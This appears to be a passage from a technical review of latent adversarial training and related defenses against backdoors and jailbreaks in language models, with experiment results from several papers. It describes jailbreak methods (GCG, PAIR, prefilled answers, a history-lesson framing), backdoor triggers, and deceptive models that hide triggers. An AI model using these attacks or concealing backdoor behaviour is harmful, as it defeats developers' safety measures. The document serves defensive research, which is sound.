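minimize over θ the sum over *i* of: the largest value of *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ + δᵢ)), *y*ᵢ) with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

where θ stands for the weights of both parts, *x*ᵢ is a training input, *y*ᵢ is its correct answer and *L* is the loss. The adversary chooses δᵢ, a change to the input whose size can't exceed ε. Latent adversarial training moves the change from the input to the activations:

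minimize over θ the sum over *i* of: the largest value of *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ) + δᵢ), *y*ᵢ) with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Casper and colleagues solve this approximately with an inner loop that looks for the worst change and an outer loop that trains the model to withstand it:

1. Run a training example through the early part of the model and record the activations.
2. Calculate which direction of change would raise the loss fastest, and shift the activations slightly that way.
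3. If the total shift is now larger than ε, shrink it back to ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Hold the shift fixed and update the weights to lower the loss.

They also clip the shifted activations, moving any value outside the range of clean activations in the current batch of examples to the nearest end of that range. This makes the adversary less likely to push the model into a state unrelated to its normal operation.

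He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that an inner loop with eight search steps uses about two thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training. Searching for a bad text prompt would take even more computation. Text consists of separate tokens, so a program can't improve a prompt by changing it slightly in the best direction, as it can with activations.

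### A dormant path in two numbers

Suppose the later part of a model computes

output = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂

with weights *w* = (1, 3), and the correct output is 1. On clean data the activations are *z* = (1, 0), so the output is exactly right. The second activation is a dormant path that only a trigger uses. If the trigger sets *z*₂ to 1, the output jumps to 4.

With squared-error loss, the gradient for *w*₂ is 2 × (output − 1) × *z*₂. Because *z*₂ is zero on clean data, this gradient would be zero even if the model made mistakes there, so ordinary training would not shrink *w*₂.

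Now an adversary shifts the activations by a vector of length 0.5. The worst shift is in the direction of the weights and adds about 0.16 to *z*₁ and 0.47 to *z*₂. The table shows the result with and without clipping, assuming this example is the only one in the batch, so that clean activations range from 0 to 1.

| Activations used in training | Output | Gradient for *w*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean: (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0 |
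| Shifted: (1.16, 0.47) | 2.58 | 1.50 |
| Shifted, then clipped: (1, 0.47) | 2.42 | 1.35 |

The gradient for *w*₂ is now positive, so the next training step makes *w*₂ smaller. Without clipping, an equally bad shift in the opposite direction also gives *w*₂ a gradient of 1.5. The weights with the lowest worst-case loss, again without clipping, are (1, 0). With these weights, the model still gets the clean example right and the trigger no longer has any effect, although the training never used it.

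Casper and colleagues set the limits at the lowest and highest activations across all the neurons in the batch. If each neuron had its own limits, the second activation could never leave zero, and the dormant path would remain.

Like pruning, latent adversarial training could also damage useful skills, since the second activation in the example could belong to a skill missing from the clean data. As long as *w*₁ stays at 1, the worst-case loss without clipping is 0.25(*w*₁² + *w*₂²), which has the same form as weight decay. The training differs more from weight decay in a deep network, because a shift in the activations passes through many later layers before it affects the output. It then penalizes whatever makes the output sensitive to the activations, not simply large weights.

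### The 2024 experiments

Casper and colleagues tried the method on an image classifier, a text classifier and a chatbot. They planted eight backdoors in each model, then fine-tuned it on data without the triggers. They compared latent adversarial training with ordinary adversarial training and with a control that shifted the activations in random directions.

The control shows whether any benefit comes from the adversary's search or just from the disturbance. In the two-number example, a random shift of length 0.5 gives *w*₂ an average gradient of 0.75, half the adversary's. If the layer had *d* activations instead of two, the average would be 1.5/*d*, while the adversary's shift would still give 1.5. With 4,000 activations, the average gradient on the dormant path from random shifts would be less than a thousandth of the adversary's.

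Robust models are often less accurate on clean data, so the researchers measured both accuracy and robustness. They ran each method with several values of ε and tested each model at several points in training. They then found the *Pareto frontier*, the set of results where neither clean performance nor robustness can improve without hurting the other. The percentages below measure how much more latent adversarial training enlarged the area under this frontier than ordinary adversarial training did, so a gain of 68% doesn't mean the method stopped 68% more attacks.

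The image classifier was a ResNet-50 with eight backdoors, each of which made it give a particular wrong label when a trigger appeared. Four triggers were square patches, and four were natural features that already appeared in some pictures. The researchers also tested the model against 18 kinds of attack that they hadn't used in training. Latent adversarial training gained 68% on the new attacks and 68% on the patch backdoors, but only 1.5% on the backdoors with natural triggers. One possible reason for the small gain is that some clean training pictures contained the natural features with correct labels, so any of the methods could have weakened those backdoors directly.

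The text classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large, had to recognize descriptions of people being injured. Each backdoor was a text of one or two sentences, repeated 250 times in the training data with the wrong label. One described a robot doctor healing a patient but was labeled as an injury. On this task, latent adversarial training gained only 1.1% on misleading texts written by people and 1.0% on the backdoors. It did best where clean performance and robustness were most evenly balanced, but other methods did better elsewhere on the frontier.

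The two methods were also more alike for text than for images. For the text models, ordinary adversarial training shifted the *embeddings*, the numbers that represent each input token, because it couldn't adjust the words gradually. Embeddings are an early internal state of the model, so the two methods differed mainly in which layer they disturbed. This may be why their results were so similar.

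The chatbot was Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 7 billion weights. Casper and colleagues first trained it on 10,000 good and 10,000 bad examples, and planted backdoors that made it continue a code word such as "alpha" or "bravo" with a nonsensical sentence. They then trained it on 10,000 good examples with each method. They did this with two datasets, Anthropic's set of paired answers and BeaverTails, whose answers are labeled for harmfulness.

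On BeaverTails, latent adversarial training made models forget bad text better than ordinary adversarial training did. On the Anthropic data, every method gave about the same trade-off, apparently because the good and bad answers were so similar. The backdoor results were contradictory. Latent adversarial training removed the nonsense sentences better with the Anthropic data, while ordinary adversarial training removed them better with BeaverTails, even though the backdoors were the same. A developer with an unknown backdoor couldn't tell which result applied to their own data.

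### Entrenched backdoors and new weaknesses

In some of the chatbot experiments, the repair training strengthened the backdoors, making the model more likely to produce the planted sentence after the code word. This happened with certain settings and stopping times under latent adversarial training, ordinary adversarial training and random shifts.

This entrenchment probably has a different cause from the one in *Sleeper Agents*, where adversarial training could teach models to recognize their triggers more precisely. Random shifts, which don't search for anything, also entrenched some backdoors, so the adversary can't be the whole explanation. Further training on good examples may sometimes be enough to entrench a backdoor. The problem is worse for a real developer because the result depends on when training stops. Casper and colleagues could follow each backdoor throughout training because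 they had planted it, but someone repairing an unknown flaw might stop when it was stronger than at the start.

Ordinary adversarial training, which used small changes to the pixels, also made most versions of the image classifier more vulnerable to the 18 attacks not used in training. Some versions became less vulnerable, and an earlier study using the same attacks had found that training on pixel changes could help.

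### Choosing settings without seeing the flaw

Casper and colleagues found latent adversarial training less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and harder to set up. The choice of layer matters a lot. They disturbed layer 3 of 24 in the text classifier and layer 4 of 32 in the chatbot. The largest gains came in the image classifier, where they disturbed the activations just after the main blocks of the network, close to the output. This is near the place Jermyn had advised developers to avoid, although an image classifier and a language model may differ in this respect.

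They chose the layer by trying several and comparing clean performance and robustness. For the text classifier, they compared layers on the same kind of misleading human-written text that they used to measure success. A developer facing an unforeseen failure has no such test. Most early layers in that classifier worked fairly well, so a reasonable guess might have been enough there. The frontiers have a similar problem because they combine the best results from many runs, while a developer has to release one model.

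He and colleagues defended language models used as classifiers by training small corrections to the activations instead of changing all the weights. The corrections worked in early or middle layers but were generally ineffective in late ones. Correcting only the last token also left the model vulnerable, because disturbances at earlier tokens still reached the output.

The limit on the size of the shift is even harder to choose. One commenter on Jermyn's post pointed out that a switch may need a very large activation to flip. Suppose the dormant path in the two-number example contributed *w*₂ × max(0, *z*₂ − 1), which is zero until *z*₂ passes 1. A shift of length 0.5 could not activate it, and the gradient for *w*₂ would be zero again. The adversary might instead make many small changes in earlier layers that together flip the switch, but finding the right combination could be as hard as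 factoring RSA-2048. A larger limit would let the adversary flip the switch directly, but would also let it force bad outputs that no real input could cause.

Casper and colleagues say that the size of a shift is hard to interpret and that the limit is hard to choose in a principled way. They tried measuring each shift relative to how much each neuron normally varies, but this made no clear difference. Later researchers still use very different limits. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) allows shifts of up to 6.0 at four places in the network, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) allows up to 2.0. The same number can mean different things in models with larger or smaller activations, so these limits are hard to compare and can't simply be copied to another model.

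Jermyn's more basic worry, which better settings wouldn't solve, was that a deceptive model might process information in a form too scrambled for any adversary to find the switch. Jermyn thought latent adversarial training would come too late for such a model and should begin before deception develops. Commenters added that the training itself might push a model toward internals that the adversary can't read, and Jermyn accepted that it could. The 2024 experiments don't address this worry because, although they repaired models that already had backdoors, the backdoors were simple associations and nothing in the models was trying to hide them.

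### States that no prompt can produce

An adversary that changes activations directly can create combinations that no real input would produce. Casper and colleagues argue that this lets training cover failures whose inputs nobody has found. But it could also waste some of the model's capacity on defending against states that will never occur.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) shows that steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations at every token, normally produces states that no prompt can produce. The number of possible prompts is finite for any maximum length, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. The paper proves, under standard assumptions about how models start training, that a steered state almost surely matches none of these points. Even a vector chosen to match at one token almost surely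 fails to match at the next.

They also looked for prompts that matched the steered activations in three models with up to about a billion weights. The search failed at the first token every time. When they chose the tokens with the closest activations instead, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model behaved as if it had not been steered. Prompts filled with examples of harmful answers could get past one model's refusals, but as these prompts became more effective, their activations moved further from the steered ones.

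The proof covers only exact matches, and a reachable state close to a steered one might cause the same behavior. Mishra and colleagues leave that question to future work. Whether the adversary's state is reachable may not matter much for training. In the two-number example, perhaps no input produces the activations (1.16, 0.47). Training on them still shrinks *w*₂, which helps when a real trigger sets *z*₂ to 1. Training on an unreachable state helps when that state and the real failure depend on the same weights.

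One test by Mishra and colleagues suggests that they sometimes do. The researchers compared an ordinary Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights to a version that had received latent adversarial training. They attacked both with 572 harmful requests. One attack forced the answer to begin with "Here", and the other steered the activations away from refusal. The table shows the attack success rate.

| Model | No attack | Answer begins with "Here" | Steering |
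|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama 3 | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| After latent adversarial training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

The training completely stopped an attack that uses only text, even though it left the model almost as vulnerable to steering as before. It was therefore useful without securing every internal state. Casper and colleagues likewise change activations only to train the model, and don't aim to stop attackers who can change them. But the text attack, "Here", is a single, simple one, and the researchers measured its success crudely, by looking for particular phrases in the answers. The hardened model also appears to come from work that gave the adversary a specific bad behavior to aim for, so the result is weaker evidence for the untargeted method.

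There is less evidence on whether the extra states waste capacity. In the 2024 experiments, latent adversarial training usually preserved clean performance better than ordinary adversarial training did. But ordinary adversarial training often reduces accuracy, so latent adversarial training could still reduce it to a lesser extent. A fair test would also have to check rarely used skills, which standard accuracy measures can miss.

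### Later tests

Tests since 2025 have used models not much larger than Llama-2-7b, and most have given the adversary more information. An untargeted adversary succeeds by making a good answer unlikely, and the easiest way to do that with a chatbot may be to make it write nonsense. Training then teaches the model to avoid nonsense, which may do little to stop competent, harmful answers. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* describes the untargeted method's benefit as generic robustness and instead gives the adversary a specific bad behavior to produce.

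Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that an adversary given a fixed harmful answer as its target keeps producing the same kind of failure. Real jailbreaks may lead a model to play a role, write code or answer in another language, and training on one kind of harmful answer may not prepare it for the others. They therefore have the adversary find several different shifts in the model's activations at once, without giving it a harmful answer as a target.

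The adversary adds each shift at an early layer and measures the average change it causes at a later layer across a batch of harmful requests. These average changes are the columns of a matrix *C*, and the adversary chooses the shifts that maximize the *nuclear norm* of *C*. The nuclear norm is large when the changes are large and point in different directions. For example, two changes of length 1 in the same direction give a nuclear norm of about 1.41, while two at right angles give 2. A shift adds much to the norm only if it affects most requests in the same way, because otherwise its effects cancel in the average. The outer loop then trains the model to refuse the harmful requests under every shift, while a KL penalty keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

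Chen and colleagues tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They report that the adversary produced a wider range of harmful answers than earlier versions did, and that the trained models were substantially harder to jailbreak and did not refuse too many harmless requests. The attacks included translated requests and requests hidden in code. The developer does not have to supply examples of either during training.

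The method still needs a collection of harmful requests and suitable refusals. It suits a developer who knows which requests a model should refuse but not which jailbreaks will get past the refusal. It doesn't help in the same way with a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in response to an innocent request, because the collection wouldn't include that request. Chen and colleagues tested only jailbreaks, so their results don't resolve the contradictory backdoor results from 2024.

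## Latent adversarial training against named behaviors

A developer who has examples of a bad behavior can give the adversary a more useful goal than making the model fail. In *targeted* latent adversarial training, the adversary shifts the model's latent activations toward a particular bad answer, and the model learns to give a good answer despite the shift. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) tested this on jailbreaks, backdoors and unlearning in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*.

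### The two losses

Each training example has a prompt, a good answer *y* and a bad answer *b*. For a request to build a bomb, *y* might be a refusal and *b* a set of instructions. Let *P*_δ(*y*) be the probability that the model gives to *y* when the adversary adds a shift δ to its activations. The adversary looks for a shift, no larger than ε, that minimizes

attack loss = −log *P*_δ(*b*) − log(1 − *P*_δ(*y*))

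The first term moves the model toward the bad answer and the second moves it away from the good one. The training program then holds the shift fixed and updates the weights to minimize the same loss with the answers swapped:

defense loss = −log *P*_δ(*y*) − log(1 − *P*_δ(*b*))

A third loss, calculated without any shift, keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts helpful.

Suppose the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the instructions 0.05. The defense loss is only 0.16, so ordinary training on this example would change the model little. If the adversary finds a shift that changes the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.7, the loss rises to 2.81, and training would change the model much more.

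A developer can use this method without knowing the jailbreak or trigger that would produce the bad behavior, but they need examples of bad answers to use as *b*. They therefore can't use it against a behavior they don't suspect.

### Jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues generated harmful requests with one language model, harmful answers with a second and refusals with a third. They then compared ordinary refusal training, which uses the defense loss without shifts, with a version that shifted the token embeddings and the activations at four layers. The table shows attack success rates for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.

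| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt, which adds an optimized string | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG, which also adds an optimized string | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
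| Many harmful examples, combined with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Training used none of these jailbreaks, so the protection extended to attacks the model hadn't seen. The model's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Because both the embeddings and the deeper layers were attacked, the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

Training with the shifts took about nine times as much compute as refusal training alone. R2D2, an earlier method that searches for adversarial text, took more than 6,500 times as much compute as refusal training. On Llama 2, the latent method did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure.

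An untargeted adversary, which isn't given a specific bad answer to aim for, gave similar or slightly worse protection than a targeted one against most of the attacks. Its protection was much worse against GCG and against attacks that write the start of the model's answer, but it did less damage to general performance. The researchers could still jailbreak the targeted version by hand, for example by presenting a question about making Molotov cocktails as part of a history lesson.

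### Backdoors with unknown triggers

For the backdoor test, Sheshadri and colleagues took five models from a public contest. Each refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a secret keyword. To try to remove the backdoors, the researchers used *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. They ran it with and without a latent adversary optimized to reverse that preference.

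A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The table covers four of the five backdoors. The last column shows the repaired model's scores when the trigger was absent.

| Trigger | Before repair | Preference training alone | With latent adversary | With latent adversary, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
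| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Both repairs used the same data, so the adversary accounts for the difference in their results. On the fifth model, preference training alone entrenched the backdoor. The paper describes the latent method as very successful in all five cases. The method greatly weakened the backdoors but apparently did not remove them, since the triggers still lowered the scores, especially "ILoveAppleJuice".

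Adding a contest team's approximate reconstructions of the triggers to the training prompts raised the four scores by only another 0.5 to 1.1 points, much less than the adversary did.

Knowing the behavior mattered more. The researchers call the backdoor's response only "vaguely known" because they trained on a public collection of harmful answers and never used outputs the trigger had produced. But they knew that the trigger unlocked harmful answers, which is what their collection contained. They suggest that the method solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*, whose models wrote exploitable code in response to ordinary requests. A collection of harmful chatbot answers might contain no such code, so a developer would first have to suspect that insecure code was the problem.

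### Unlearning

In unlearning, the adversary tries to help the model predict the text it is supposed to forget, and training makes the model predict that text badly despite this help. Sheshadri and colleagues first tried to remove Llama 2's knowledge of Harry Potter. When a prompt included a summary of the books, the model's familiarity score was 0.575 originally, 0.116 after ordinary unlearning and 0.039 after unlearning with the adversary. The adversary also lowered the MMLU score from 45.6% to 43.9%.

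They then added the adversary to gradient ascent and RMU to remove knowledge of biological weapons from Zephyr-7B. To test relearning, they fine-tuned each model up to 20 times on the same two examples from the forget set.

| Method | Biology score after unlearning and relearning |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 63.0% |
| Gradient ascent with adversary | 55.4% |
| RMU | 50.3% |
| RMU with adversary | 43.0% |

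The original model scored 62.5%, so two examples were enough to undo ordinary gradient ascent completely. Training with the adversary made the knowledge somewhat harder to recover but didn't make unlearning secure. Across the biology and cybersecurity tests, relearning recovered an average of 59.9% of the lost score with the adversary and 74.7% without it.

### Training on personality traits

A targeted adversary needs a bad answer to push the model toward, but that answer doesn't have to be about the harm the developer wants to prevent. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King et al., 2026) trained models on 66 statements like those in personality questionnaires, with no harmful requests among them. The models had to agree with 45 statements describing good traits, such as following rules and cooperating, and disagree with 21 describing bad ones, such as malice and flattery. The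 adversary pushed them toward the opposite responses.

On Llama 3, trait training cut the success rate of direct harmful requests from 17% to 5% and of GCG attacks from 27% to zero. Across five of the additional collections of harmful requests and one collection of polite requests, the average failure rate fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. Targeted training on explicit harms gave similar protection against the jailbreaks, but it lowered the score on grade-school mathematics from 75.4% to 45.8%, while trait training lowered it only to 73.7%.

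Llama 2 benefited much less. GCG's success rate fell from 40% to 34%, and that of TAP, which searches through many rewritten requests, fell only from 21% to 20%. Targeted training on explicit harms almost completely stopped both attacks, but the model then answered only 13% of ordinary harmless requests, down from 78%.

The method reduces training data more than training time. Le and colleagues compare their 66 statements with the 154,500 examples used in earlier targeted training, more than 2,000 times as many. Most of those examples were harmless ones included to keep the model useful. Training time fell from 45–90 minutes to 5–10 minutes.

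### Were the test harms really unseen?

Le and colleagues treat all the harmful requests as a test of generalization, since none appeared in training. But they tried many combinations of settings and chose the one with the lowest attack success rate among those that lowered MMLU scores by at most 2%, so the jailbreak results guided the choice of model. The additional collections are a cleaner test if they played no part in that choice, but they contain the same broad kind of request.

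The original Llama 3 had already learned to refuse harmful requests before this training, and it handled about 93% of the requests in the additional collections correctly. The new training may have made the model refuse more reliably without teaching it to recognize new harms. Le and colleagues compare their results on those collections only with the original model's, so they don't show that traits generalize better than explicit examples of harm.

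Refusing too much could also explain some of the improvement. The trait-trained model refused 97.3% of harmless prompts designed to look harmful, compared with 99.6% for the model trained on explicit harms. Le and colleagues call this better calibration, but both models were almost useless on these prompts.

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, addresses several of these doubts. The main version of its method trains the model to disagree with 66 statements of bad traits. On the 8-billion-weight Qwen3, it reduced most attack success rates to nearly zero. The model refused 66% of the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, compared with 53% for the original and 99% after targeted training on harms. So blanket refusal doesn't explain the whole effect, at least in this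 model.

They also tested Mistral-7B, which had received much less safety training:

| Attack | Original Mistral | After trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 79% | 33% |
| GCG | 78% | 3% |
| AutoPrompt | 74% | 1% |
| PAIR | 73% | 25% |
| TAP | 68% | 17% |

This is better evidence of generalization, because the researchers had chosen the method's main settings on Qwen3. They report no tuning for Mistral, although they trained it for 8 steps instead of the 30 they used on Qwen3. The model resisted optimized attacks well but, oddly, still complied with a third of plain harmful requests.

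The training prompt included a sample refusal, which could have taught the model to refuse. When Merzouk and colleagues removed it, direct requests still succeeded only 4% of the time on Qwen3. They then changed the statements by reversing the correct responses, shuffling them or using irrelevant traits, such as an interest in art. These changes could also lower attack success, but they damaged general knowledge much more. This complicates the claim by Le and colleagues that good traits cause the improvement. In their experiment, reversing the responses raised TAP's success rate to 38%, from 26% against the original Llama 3.

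Teaching a model to reject 66 unpleasant statements may strengthen the same internal direction it uses to refuse requests. Merzouk and colleagues suggest comparing the direction this training strengthens with the refusal direction, but haven't done so. If the two match, this training should help against jailbreaks but do little about backdoors that respond to harmless requests, though neither paper tested backdoors.

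### A more concentrated refusal

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova et al., 2025) examines how latent adversarial training changes Llama 2's internal representation of refusal. The study used the untargeted method, so its results may not apply to the targeted one.

They averaged the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other to get a *refusal direction*. An attacker who can change the activations can delete this direction and make the model comply. Latent training concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although the researchers had expected it to spread refusal over more, which would make this attack harder. The two main directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the activation differences between harmful and harmless instructions, compared with 54% in the original model.

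The table shows how often each model still refused harmful requests after the attack.

| Model under attack | Using its own direction | Using the latent-trained model's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| After training on shifted embeddings | 38.1% | 13.7% |
| After latent adversarial training | 16.9% | 16.9% |

The difference between 20.4% and 16.9% could be due to chance. The clearer weakness is that the direction from the latent-trained model worked better against the other two models than their own directions did. An attacker could apply latent training to a copy of an open model, extract the direction and use it against the original. The attack requires access to the model's activations, so it matters mostly for open-weight models. The latent-trained model did slightly better than the original against the original model's direction, refusing 25.8% of requests.

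### Comparison with newer defenses

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* compares targeted latent training with CC-Delta, a defense that doesn't change the model's weights. CC-Delta uses a sparse autoencoder, which translates the model's activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. It finds the features that change when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request, and shifts them back while the model runs. Unlike latent training, CC-Delta needs examples of jailbreaks.

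The table gives a safety score followed by a usefulness score, both out of 100. Usefulness is the average score on tests of knowledge, instruction following and fluency. The CC-Delta figures are for a setting that limits the loss on each of these tests to 10 points.

| Model | Original | Latent training | CC-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 53.9 / 74.2 | 91.3 / 65.5 | 63.3 / 70.7 |
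| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 56.2 / 84.4 | 99.3 / 60.8 | 70.5 / 80.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 67.5 / 84.2 | 99.8 / 35.9 | 74.1 / 80.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 53.3 / 84.7 | 79.5 / 83.1 | 70.4 / 79.5 |

On Qwen, latent training beat this setting of CC-Delta on both scores. On Llama 3.1, it nearly eliminated harmful answers but reduced the instruction-following score from 84.5 to 17.4. The paper reports that a stronger setting of CC-Delta can be about as safe on Llama 3.1 and leave the model much more useful. The comparison is uneven because latent training used about twice as much data and the researchers tested only one version of it per model. Sheshadri and colleagues warned that the choice of data, layers and shift size makes a large difference, so better settings might have done less damage.

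Average success rates can also understate a model's exposure, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) measured success using the best of several attacks. Its method, which trains on a wider range of generated prompts, reduced the success rate to 18%, while other kinds of adversarial training left it between 75% and 93%.

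Chen and colleagues, who developed the target-free method, found that targeted training on Llama 3 helped less with requests hidden in code than with translated requests. It cut the harmfulness score from 10.0 to 4.2 for translated requests, but only from 22.3 to 19.2 for requests hidden in code. Two other latent methods and the one from *Closing the Distribution Gap* did little better on code. The target-free method reduced the code score to 8.3. After target-free training, the model refused 19.5% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, compared with 38.4% after targeted training and 10.0% for the original model.

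Chen and colleagues tested whether variety was responsible by training Qwen with different sets of shifts and keeping everything else the same. Training with one targeted shift at a time protected the model less than training with 512 varied ones, and the 64 most dissimilar of those worked as well as all 512. This supports their argument that a single kind of bad answer is too narrow a target.

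## Planting known backdoors to remove unknown ones

Targeted latent training needs examples of the bad behavior. Some researchers instead plant a backdoor of their own in the suspect model, then train the model to ignore it. They hope that any backdoor already in the model will disappear too. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a trigger and a behavior, such as a made-up word that makes the model insult the user.
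2. Fine-tune the suspect model on examples that pair the two, until the trigger works reliably.
3. Fine-tune it again on texts that contain the trigger but continue normally.
4. Check that the planted trigger no longer works.

Researchers then also test a second backdoor, which they treated as unknown during the repair.

Unlike ordinary retraining data, the repair examples contain a trigger, so they activate at least one backdoor. Whether the repair also affects other backdoors depends on how much they have in common with that one inside the model.

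### Eight backdoors in one model

Bouger and colleagues planted eight backdoors with three-word triggers and removed them one at a time. Two switched the text to French or German, two made it positive or negative, and two changed it to upper or lower case. The last two made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The researchers used six models with 1 to 8 billion weights, from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families.

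The researchers planted the backdoors over 50 training steps, with each backdoor in 1% of the examples. Each removal took 20 steps on new web text. In 1% of these examples, the researchers inserted one trigger and kept the original continuation, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. A control run on web text without triggers left all the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the results.

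In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that changed letter case also suppressed the French one. Removing the French backdoor also suppressed most of the others. Scores on three general tests stayed within about a point of the control's.

Removing a backdoor from any of the other three classes left the two fixed-sentence triggers working almost every time, but removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general change in style does. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor would then disturb parts that other backdoors use, while removing those others would leave enough of the mechanism for the fixed sentence to keep working.

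The Gaperon models provide the most realistic test. Their developers deliberately included the French and German backdoors in pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. In the larger model, removing the lowercase backdoor weakened both pretraining backdoors. A developer might therefore weaken a backdoor from pretraining by planting and removing a new one, although removing most of the new ones had little effect on the old ones.

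Transfer also increased when more of the removal examples contained the trigger or when the training steps were larger. A developer could try a stronger repair but wouldn't know how strong it needed to be.

All eight triggers were three unusual words in the middle of ordinary text, and Bouger and colleagues concede that the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern. They replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. This is only one pair, and the researchers note that other pairs showed stronger transfer in the main experiment.

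Another useful control would be to insert three unusual words that had never been a trigger. If that weakened the backdoors just as much, the developer wouldn't need to plant a backdoor.

### Measuring the distance between two removals

Bouger and colleagues expected a removal to transfer when it changed the model in much the same way as the other backdoor's own removal. To test this, they defined the *Cross Activation Shift Distance* (CASD). Let *h*_ℓ(*x*) be the activation of one component of the model, such as an attention head, at the last token of a text *x*. Let *h*′_ℓ(*x*) be the same activation after a removal. The size of the change is

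*d*_ℓ(*x*) = δ(*h*_ℓ(*x*), *h*′_ℓ(*x*))

where δ is a measure of distance, usually based on the angle between the two activations. The researchers average this over many texts that end with the trigger of backdoor *b*. Writing the average as *D*_ℓ, the distance between the removal of another backdoor *a* and the removal of *b* is

CASD = sum over all components ℓ of |*D*_ℓ(removal of *a*) − *D*_ℓ(removal of *b*)|

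Suppose a model has three components, and removing the French backdoor changes them by 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02 on texts with the French trigger. If removing the German backdoor changes them by 0.25, 0.12 and 0.02 on the same texts, the distance between the two removals is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0 = 0.07. If removing the "BOB" backdoor changes them by 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02, its distance from the French removal is 0.33. The theory predicts that the German removal is more likely than the "BOB" removal to suppress the French backdoor.

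The researchers calculated the distance throughout each removal and compared it with the attack success rate of the surviving backdoor. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a greater distance always goes with a higher success rate and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.929 for Llama 3.1 8B and was 0.721 for the larger Gaperon model. Success rates often stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply.

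These figures probably overstate how much the metric explains. Each training step counts as a separate point, and in any removal that transfers, the distance and the success rate both fall as training continues. Some similarity is also unavoidable, because a model that ignores the French trigger continues the text normally whichever removal taught it to, and its activations will probably reflect that. CASD also compares only the sizes of the changes, so two removals could have a distance of zero even if they move the activations in different directions.

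A developer can't use CASD to certify a repair. Calculating it requires texts with the unknown trigger and a version of the model with that backdoor already removed, and a developer who had both wouldn't need transfer. A developer also can't use a threshold from known backdoors, because it varied between them and was higher for those from pretraining.

### Different triggers, same behavior

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, varied the form of the trigger much more. Their unknown backdoors made a model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. One was triggered by a long random string, another by a request rewritten in the style of Shakespeare, and a third by a particular sentence structure. The researchers used 200 examples to plant a *dummy* backdoor that had the same effect but was triggered by "BadMagic". They then trained the model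 on 200 refusals of requests containing "BadMagic". The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Unknown trigger | Before repair | After training on refusals without a trigger | After planting and removing the dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

The rates for a Qwen and a Mistral model fell to 3% or less. Refusal training alone did much worse, so the dummy trigger helped. The triggers had little in common on the surface, so the models probably hadn't just learned to ignore one kind of odd phrase.

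The random string was more similar to the dummy trigger, "BadMagic", than it looks. Before the researchers planted the dummy, adding "BadMagic" to requests already got past refusals 33% of the time in the model with the random-string backdoor, compared with 5% for requests with no trigger. In the models with the other two backdoors, "BadMagic" worked less than 10% of the time.

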